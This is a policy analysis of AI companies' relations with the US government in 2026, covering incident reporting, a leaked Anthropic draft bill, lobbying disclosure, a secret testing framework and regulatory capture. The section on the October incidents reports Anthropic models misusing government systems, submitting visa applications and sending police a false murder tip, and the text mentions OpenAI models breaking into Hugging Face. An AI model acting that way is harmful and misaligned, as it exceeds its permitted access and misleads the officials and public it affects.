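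An outside review is meant to convince people who doubt the company. Anthropic could have kept Moussouris and added a second reviewer whom the White House already trusted, or asked CAISI to name one. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, had been on Anthropic's board since February and could probably have spotted the problem quickly. Choosing experts by party would still be a bad habit. Moussouris's hat has no bearing on whether her analysis of the code was right, and a reviewer picked to please one administration would be less useful to everyone else.

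### The incidents Anthropic reported in October

In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had misused government and other systems. It told US officials on Thursday 8 October and published a report the following evening. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the incidents included the visa applications to the State Department and a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them. Anthropic's report confirmed the Philadelphia incident but gave no details about the other government agencies.

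Amodei did not mention the incidents when he went to the White House on 29 September to sign an accord on controlling such models. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and said it was working with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, on a process for reporting incidents. AI companies complain that the administration's process is not straightforward.

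The task force dated the discovery only to late September, so Amodei may not have known about it when he met Trump. But Anthropic still waited at least eight days, and it had reason to know that officials would mind. On 10 August dozens of members of Congress had asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information about earlier security lapses. On 2 September Representative Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had disclosed enough. Senators from both parties also questioned OpenAI that month about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

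Anthropic had a defensible reason to finish its reviews first, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong and a correction can look like a cover-up. Reporting in two stages mostly avoids this problem. On the first day, the company tells the agency what it has found, whether the activity has stopped and when it expects to know more. It sends the full report later. An early call would have done Anthropic little harm, since the visa applications had failed.

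The late call also led the task force to demand that every developer disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that the leaders did not explain how they would enforce it.

The timing of the public report did not help either. Anthropic and OpenAI both regularly publish important news on Friday nights and weekends, according to Curi. Regulators wonder whether the companies are trying to draw less attention to bad news before their stock market listings or whether their teams are just inexperienced.

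### Senator Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to ask how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". He also cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. At the time, investors were discussing valuing the company at almost $2 trillion.

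Amodei was at least consistent. A company may sell shares in a dangerous business if it tells buyers about the danger, and he had been describing it publicly. Moreno objected mostly to the tone and wanted to hear more about how the technology could protect the country.

The warnings do make some private conversations harder. In June Amodei had to persuade officials that a bypass of Fable 5 was minor, two months after his company had presented Mythos as a serious hacking risk. One official told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay away. A particular bypass can be harmless even though Mythos is dangerous, but a company that has publicized the danger has to explain the difference before an incident occurs.

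### The confusion over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- The Commerce Department could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
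- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would check the models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

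The last provision caused much of the confusion in Washington, because Anthropic had broadly opposed letting federal law override state AI laws. The 50-person threshold also drew criticism, but that criticism was less fair because California's AI laws contain a similar threshold.

Safety advocates had more substantial complaints. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving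 the model on the market. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic gave two replies. A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating "with federal and state lawmakers since June", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Both replies can be true if the draft followed the June proposals in outline but got the details wrong. But officials heard the company defend the text and then start rewriting it within days, which Curi reports added to their distrust.

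The bigger inconsistency is that Amodei had publicly asked in the summer for a federal agency with the power to block a model's release, but under the draft the agency would first have to win in court. After June, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge to rule before another letter from Commerce could take effect. Hashim reads the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable government. Anthropic could have made that argument openly, and some of its critics might have accepted it.

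OpenAI has faced similar suspicions. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. OpenAI says it has engaged with the administration, state governments and both political parties.

Both the draft bill and Amodei's memo about OpenAI in March leaked, so a company should assume that anything it circulates will become public. Curi concludes that company chiefs should "do less". That is good advice for hasty memos and weekend essays but bad advice for incidents, which officials wanted to hear about sooner. It is also doubtful when applied to warnings about risk. If Amodei believes there is a 25% chance of disaster, keeping quiet to calm a senator would mislead the public and his own investors.

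### Who should lead?

Four kinds of people can represent a company in these talks.

| Who leads | What they bring | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The chief | Power to agree to almost anything; officials want to hear from the person in charge | Time, and distance from the dispute; a personal quarrel becomes the company's quarrel |
| A technical co-founder | Detailed knowledge of the model, and enough standing to commit the company | Political experience; the company also loses an engineer for weeks |
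| A former diplomat or official | Knowledge of how agencies decide and whom to call | Detailed technical knowledge; often a reputation for belonging to one party |
| A hired lobbyist | Personal contacts in the current administration | Authority, technical knowledge, and contacts that outlast the administration |

Anthropic tried all four within a few months. Tom Brown, a technical co-founder, and Sarah Heck, a former diplomat, were leading together when the June controls ended. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic nearly hired a Republican to run government relations, then called it off and promoted Heck. Kahn says she worked at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, while Axios says it was under Barack Obama, though a career diplomat could have served under both.

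On 4 August Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. He also worked in the Obama administration, and Anthropic says he has worked in two others. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reports that a spokesperson called him a consensus builder. Oren Cass, a friend of his who runs a conservative think tank, expects him to be "open-minded" about the current administration's views.

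Cuéllar, who negotiates for Anthropic, reports to its president, Daniela Amodei, and works in San Francisco. To take the job, he left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a four-person independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. His departure left the trust with three members until it could find a successor.

His arrival did not prevent the October disputes. A diplomat can call the State Department on the day of an incident only if the engineers who find it tell him that day, and two months may not have been long enough to set up that kind of reporting.

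Other companies have chosen people with more obvious appeal to Trump's circle. Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, who was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and has close ties to his family, to help lead its AI strategy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane worked on Democratic campaigns early in his career, but his later work fighting regulation for the crypto industry won him admirers around Trump. Lehane has concentrated on the states, where he thinks proposals have a better chance than in Congress. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, for the Northeast and a Republican, Caulder Harvill-Childs, for the Southeast.

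Both companies have also recruited from the administration. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a team on the social and political effects of AI, starting in July, according to The Next Web (2026). A report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), lists more recent hires. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, joined Anthropic in September to work on its computing strategy. Around the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had hired Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

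These recruits know how particular offices work and what worries the people in them. Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the same outlet that companies had learned from Anthropic's troubles the value of good relations with the White House. But the advantage fades as officials move on, and it can become a handicap. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against moves between government and industry, has identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry and wants the next Democratic administration not to hire senior staff from AI firms.

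On this evidence, a former official should run the relationship from week to week, and a technical co-founder should negotiate when the dispute is about a model. Lobbyists are most useful as advisers. They could, for example, have warned the company about Moussouris's profile picture. The chief should take the first call from a cabinet secretary, because sending someone else looks evasive, and should otherwise step in only to make commitments that nobody else can. The case for the co-founder rests mainly on Brown's example, though, and Anthropic was fixing its safeguards while he negotiated, so the fixes may also have helped.

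### A call at noon

Suppose an official asks a company at noon on a Friday to withdraw its newest model by 6 p.m. because a rival has reported a jailbreak. The model earns $10 million a day.

| Option | What it costs | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | All its revenue; security teams and other customers lose a tool; there is no official order to challenge in court | Goodwill, and time to investigate |
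| Withdraw it in part | Some revenue; officials may say it is not enough | Most customers keep the service, and the riskiest uses stop |
| Ask for the evidence | An hour or two; it can look like stalling | Engineers can check the claim |
| Refuse | The government may issue an order, with harder terms | The model stays on sale, at least for now |

Rough arithmetic can help the company choose between the first option, withdrawing the model voluntarily, and the last, refusing. A three-day voluntary withdrawal costs $30 million. If the company refuses and the government imposes an 18-day order, as it did in June, the company loses $180 million. Refusing is then cheaper only if the chance of an order is below one in six. If officials would probably keep a withdrawn model offline for nine days, that threshold rises to one in two. So the company should try to agree on an end date before it withdraws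 anything.

The figures don't account for precedent, which is a reason not to give in. If a company takes down a model whenever someone calls to ask, it will get more of these calls, some of them prompted by competitors.

The company can use more than one option over the course of the day. Whoever takes the call should immediately ask for the request in writing, the legal authority behind it, and the exact prompt and the model's answer. One person then stays in touch with the officials while engineers try to reproduce the jailbreak. By two o'clock the company can offer a partial withdrawal, such as sending all security-related coding requests to an older model or limiting the new model to customers whose identity the company has checked.

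If the engineers confirm a serious problem, or still cannot tell by four, the company should offer to withdraw the model for three days in return for a meeting with government testers. It can reasonably refuse if the engineers can show officials that the jailbreak adds nothing to what other models do, or if a sudden withdrawal would endanger people. Even then, it should keep the partial withdrawal in place while the two sides argue.

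Almost none of this is possible in six hours unless the company has prepared for it:

- A deputy needs written authority to withdraw a model, and a phone number that officials already have.
- Engineers need to have built and tested the switch for a partial withdrawal. Anthropic had no way to cut off only its foreign users in June.
- Some technical staff need security clearances, because officials may refuse to show classified evidence to anyone else.
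- The company and the government should have agreed on outside reviewers, and preferably on a scale of severity, before they disagree about a jailbreak.
- Customers such as hospitals need a fallback model and a warning that they may have to use it.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that some experts think companies and officials could have avoided the summer's scramble over model releases. A company can do most of the preparation alone, but it needs the government's agreement on reviewers and severity.

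### The case against adapting

A company that changes its positions to please officials may lose employees and customers. Brendan Steinhauser, a right-leaning supporter of AI regulation who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Kahn that a change of stance might alienate Anthropic's employees, who are scarce and could easily work elsewhere. It might also drive away customers who chose Claude because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. When OpenAI accepted those terms, many people dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude.

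Amodei has made openly disagreeing with the government part of Anthropic's identity. In October 2025 he said of the White House, "When we disagree, we're going to say so." Earlier that year, Anthropic moved its legal work from two large law firms after they settled with Trump. Amodei reportedly told staff he would not work with firms that gave in, so they would notice if he gave in himself.

Flattery also has uncertain benefits. Kahn thinks it has largely kept the other technology giants from becoming targets, but Meta still faces its antitrust case, and Trump reportedly mocked some of the chiefs in private for fawning.

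The objection applies to only some of the skills. Anthropic can answer the phone, report an incident the day it happens and explain a jailbreak clearly without giving up anything it believes, but praising the president or choosing experts by party would require it to. The draft bill is a harder case, because Anthropic wanted protection from the kind of order it had received in June, and asking for that protection angered safety advocates who had usually been on its side.

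Adapting to one administration can also hurt a company under the next. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress, and Democrats won both houses in November. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had told Curi that his party should make an issue of "the AI industry's political money".

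## Who can check what company chiefs and officials agree in private?

US disclosure law covers donors and professional lobbyists much better than it covers chief executives. Senator Murphy can therefore find much of the AI industry's political money in public records, but he would have more trouble finding out what Dario Amodei told Howard Lutnick on 12 June.

### What US law makes public

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies to register their lobbyists and report on their work every quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20% of working time on lobbying over three months, or about 13 working days. A chief executive could spend two full weeks preparing for and making calls to cabinet secretaries without having to register.

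Federal lobbying reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so lobbying on the first day of a quarter can take almost four months to appear. The reports list the company's lobbyists, the issues, the agencies contacted and the total cost, but not which officials the lobbyists spoke to or when. They are most useful for tracking spending. OpenAI, for example, reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

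If the president or an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the group to have a charter and a balanced membership. The group must normally announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep minutes. Officials can avoid these rules by asking each guest for a personal opinion instead of seeking the group's advice. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit held that the act covers only groups with an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose.

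A committee made up only of federal officials is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, however often it consults companies. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted industry executives in 2001, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005 that the act did not apply because no outsider had a vote or a veto. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are all officials, so they can probably consult AI companies without the act applying.

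Presidents Obama and Biden published the names of most White House visitors, usually three or four months after the visit, though no law required it. Trump ended the practice in his first term and has not revived it in his second. The public can start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034. He can keep confidential advice closed for another seven years.

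The Freedom of Information Act is faster in theory, since agencies have 20 working days to respond to a request. It covers departments such as Commerce and the Treasury but not the president's closest staff, including his chief of staff. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the act also covers the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, both of which deal with AI companies.

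Campaigns must name anyone who gives more than $200, and so must super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums. Both report at least quarterly in an election year, but in other years a super PAC has to report only twice. Some nonprofit groups that spend money on politics do not have to name their donors. The public knows that Anthropic gave $20 million to one of them, Public First Action, in February 2026 because the company announced it.

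A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its main risks, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Duball reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and wrote that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Listed companies must also report certain major events within four business days, but this rule doesn't cover a private call with a cabinet secretary.

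### Brussels and London

Since December 2014, European Commissioners have had to publish their meetings with companies and other lobbyists within two weeks. In 2025 the Commission extended the rule to all of its roughly 1,500 managers and began requiring minutes. Biguri and Stahl could count Google's 55 meetings because the Commission had published them.

The rule exempts social and spontaneous encounters, as well as meetings that are part of an official procedure, such as a competition case. It also does not apply to national leaders, so it did not require President Macron to record his meetings with Amodei and Altman.

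British departments publish brief descriptions of ministers' meetings with outside organizations every quarter, usually about three months after the quarter ends, so the wait is usually three to six months. The records show that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025. The Guardian later reported that the two men had discussed giving everyone in Britain the paid version of ChatGPT, at a possible cost of £2 billion, but the records do not show this. Britain's lobbying register does not cover such meetings, because it includes only consultants who lobby for clients, not a company's own staff.

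A journalist or a member of parliament can use even a bare entry to find out which minister to question. Americans could ask about Jassy's call to Bessent only after a leak revealed it.

### What a citizen could learn about the lunch of 29 September

The White House lunch at which Trump and six companies agreed on a voluntary safety accord was unusually visible. The evening before, CNN named several guests, although the White House had not yet confirmed the event (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds*, 2026). The next morning, Isenstadt and Curi published names from a leaked list of 31 people who had accepted (*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, 2026).

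| Source | What it reveals about the lunch | When |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks to journalists | Who planned to attend | The evening before and that morning |
| Trump's posts and remarks | The seating chart and his account of the discussion | The same day |
| Lobbying reports | That a company lobbied on AI between July and September, and the total cost | By 20 October |
| Freedom of information requests | Possibly emails and briefing notes from Commerce or the Treasury, with deletions | About a month by law, often much longer |
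| Stock market filings | New risks to the business, but not what anyone said | By about 9 November for large companies whose quarter ended on 30 September |
| Donation records | Guests' gifts to campaigns and super PACs | Within weeks or months, depending on the recipient |
| Advisory committee notices | Nothing, because one lunch is unlikely to count as a committee | Never |
| Visitor logs | Names and times of arrival | January 2034 at the earliest, unless the White House publishes them |

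Almost everything the public knows about Trump's lunch with AI executives came from journalists or from Trump. He told reporters that the executives had agreed companies should police themselves. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a chief executive who was there said Amodei had raised safety concerns. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei argued against self-regulation or only wanted it to be stricter.

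The guests Isenstadt and Curi name were officials, executives and investors. None represented a consumer group, a union or an independent research organization. An advisory committee with those members would have had trouble meeting the legal requirement for balanced membership.

Trump's dinner with Amodei two days earlier left even less of a record. A European Commissioner who had discussed policy with Amodei that evening would normally have had to publicly disclose the meeting by 11 October.

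### The confidential framework of August 2026

The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August is harder to check because even its rules are not public. Trump's June order classified the threshold for covered models but not the framework, and many observers expected the framework to be published. A White House official said the government would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

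Officials went through the text with companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings described its main terms in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model, meaning one that users cannot download, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
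- During the government's review, which can last up to 30 days, fewer employees may use the model. It stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gains access.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem before launch.

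There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. An attacker could learn from the threshold which abilities the government fears most, and companies need to protect their designs. But a foreign spy would gain little from knowing which office makes the final decision or how a company can appeal. Officials may have been reluctant to publish partly because doing so would have exposed how vague the definitions are.

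The five senators who had asked about the government's standards and legal authority were all Democrats: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. They addressed their letter to six officials in six offices (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also objected that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

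In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It sued four government offices on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later it had 132 pages from the White House science office, almost entirely blacked out. They showed little more than that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein,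 had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

The two sides reached an agreement over documents in September. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy can ask a judge to order their release, but companies may have taken several more models through the process before the judge rules.

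### Two charges of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the firms being regulated. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Critics accuse AI companies both of weakening rules and of asking for strict rules that only those companies can meet.

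For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 specialists in AI policy. The specialists mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals far ahead of others. They mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence the problems officials choose to work on, in 15 interviews, and companies' control of information in nine. The study is useful as a list of ways regulatory capture could happen, but it did not test whether industry influence had changed any particular decision.

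Some later evidence supports their fears. The review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30 after the industry objected, and three large developers edited the framework before outsiders could read it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers were criticizing the government's improvised approach while technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

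The exemption for open models may be another example. Jensen Huang, who publicly supports such models, met Lutnick and Trump in the week before the 4 August meetings, and Nvidia's staff then took part in them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia benefits when more organizations run their own models, because they need chips. But the administration had its own reason to exempt open models, because it already wanted American ones to compete with Chinese ones. Minutes of Huang's meetings might show whether he asked for the exemption.

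In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies. SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic endorsed that year, applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

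The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge for SB 53. It is weaker evidence against it for licensing, because a start-up that trained a very capable model might need a certificate long before it earned $500 million. Sacks is also not a neutral judge, since he is a venture capitalist. Isenstadt and Curi list him at the September lunch under his firm, Craft Ventures.

The August framework covers only the most advanced closed models, so most small developers escape the review. But they cannot read the rules that might apply to their next model, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this secrecy. Publishing the framework would remove most of the large companies' head start, because that head start comes from the secrecy.

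### Do the replies justify private bargaining?

Officials need to talk to the firms because nobody else knows the models as well, but this justifies the conversations more than the secrecy. US drug regulators also depend on data from the companies they regulate, yet they publish reviews of the drugs they approve and hold public hearings with outside experts on some of them, while protecting trade secrets.

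Bargaining is also faster than legislation. The government took Fable 5 offline within a day of Jassy's warning, and Congress could not have passed a law in that time. The need for speed can justify skipping public hearings during an emergency, but it hardly justifies withholding the framework, which officials spent two months writing and were still keeping secret in October.

The companies' best reply is that several chiefs have asked for binding rules, which firms trying to avoid regulation would not normally do. But Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation, so the request alone cannot settle the matter. The details of those rules are more revealing, especially who writes the tests, who pays the testers and which companies are exempt.

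### The chiefs' proposals of July 2026

In the plans they published that summer, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to lead. Axios explained that they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

Amodei's plan is the strictest, because his agency could block releases from its first day. But he modeled it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose record shows the risk of regulatory capture. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency without enough engineers might also delegate such work to the companies it regulates.

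Hassabis's proposed standards body would resemble FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the idea. The body could hire specialists at industry salaries, but it would depend on money from the companies it judges.

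Wheeler, who wrote about the chiefs' G7 proposals for Brookings, warned that purely technical standards would offer "the appearance of accountability but without substance". He also wanted rules on how the companies treat competitors and the public. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google and Meta.

Altman compared his international forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies that refused to follow the forum's standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. The penalty would work only if the countries with the best models agreed to impose it. It would also give American companies and their government a good deal of power over everyone else.

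Any of these plans could burden start-ups more than the three chiefs' companies. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for small developers' tests, or by requiring certification only for models above a certain level of ability.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

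These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they may not gain much time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and competitors have not stopped. Outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic to know whether it keeps its promises.

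Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal the same day. They wanted the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI suggested perplexity as the yardstick, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan works for a competitor, but anyone with access to the models could check his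 objections.

A better yardstick would not settle who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If the companies judge each other, they have an interest in being lenient, or in being strict with whoever is ahead. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also need protection from antitrust law. Both problems are reasons to involve a government.

### What would have helped in June?

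Meeting records would have changed the least on 12 June itself. Suppose officials had to log every call with a company about a possible restriction, recording the time, the participants and what each side asked for, and publish the log within two weeks. The public would have known by 26 June whether officials first called Anthropic early on Friday or at 1 p.m., and whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw or refused only to withdraw the model. Both sides might also have chosen their words more carefully.

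The main drawback of publishing names is that Jassy might not have warned anyone if he had expected to see his name online. Officials could delay publishing the name of someone who reports a danger, as long as they recorded it and showed it to the relevant committees of Congress. A rule like the one in Brussels, which covers only formal meetings, would have missed most of what happened in June, because so much of it happened by phone.

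Officials gave Anthropic incompatible conditions for bringing back Fable 5. If they had published their criteria for intervention, Amodei would have known which conditions applied, and officials would have had to explain how much extra help a jailbreak must give an attacker before they act. They could keep the exact test scores secret while publishing who decides, what evidence they need, how long an order lasts and how to appeal.

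The president could order this immediately without Congress, but he could also ignore his own order. Companies might also learn to satisfy the criteria without making their models safer.

Independent testing would have helped most with the argument over whether the bypass was narrow. A tester who had Amazon's prompt on Thursday could have tried it on Fable 5 and its competitors before the government's Friday deadline. Anthropic's comparison came later, and the NSA has not published its results. The test would have given Bessent better evidence than Amodei's word, but it would not have ended the dispute, because officials also worried about what other attackers might find.

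CAISI was the obvious candidate to check private agreements, but it could not publish freely in June. Its successor's staff have since been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The outside auditors in the September accord report to a committee of the company's board. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. An auditor would be more useful to the public if it had the right to publish and funding that neither the company nor the White House could cut off.

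Of these remedies, only a statute could bind the president, but its effect in June would have depended on its wording. Under Amodei's summer plan, a federal agency would have tested Fable 5 before the launch and could have blocked it. Under the bill Anthropic drafted later, the Commerce Department would first have had to convince a court that the bypass met the bill's high threshold for harm. The department would probably have failed, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. Either law would have given Anthropic a written decision to challenge and applied the same test to OpenAI.

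Congress would also have to pass it. Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier models, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses.
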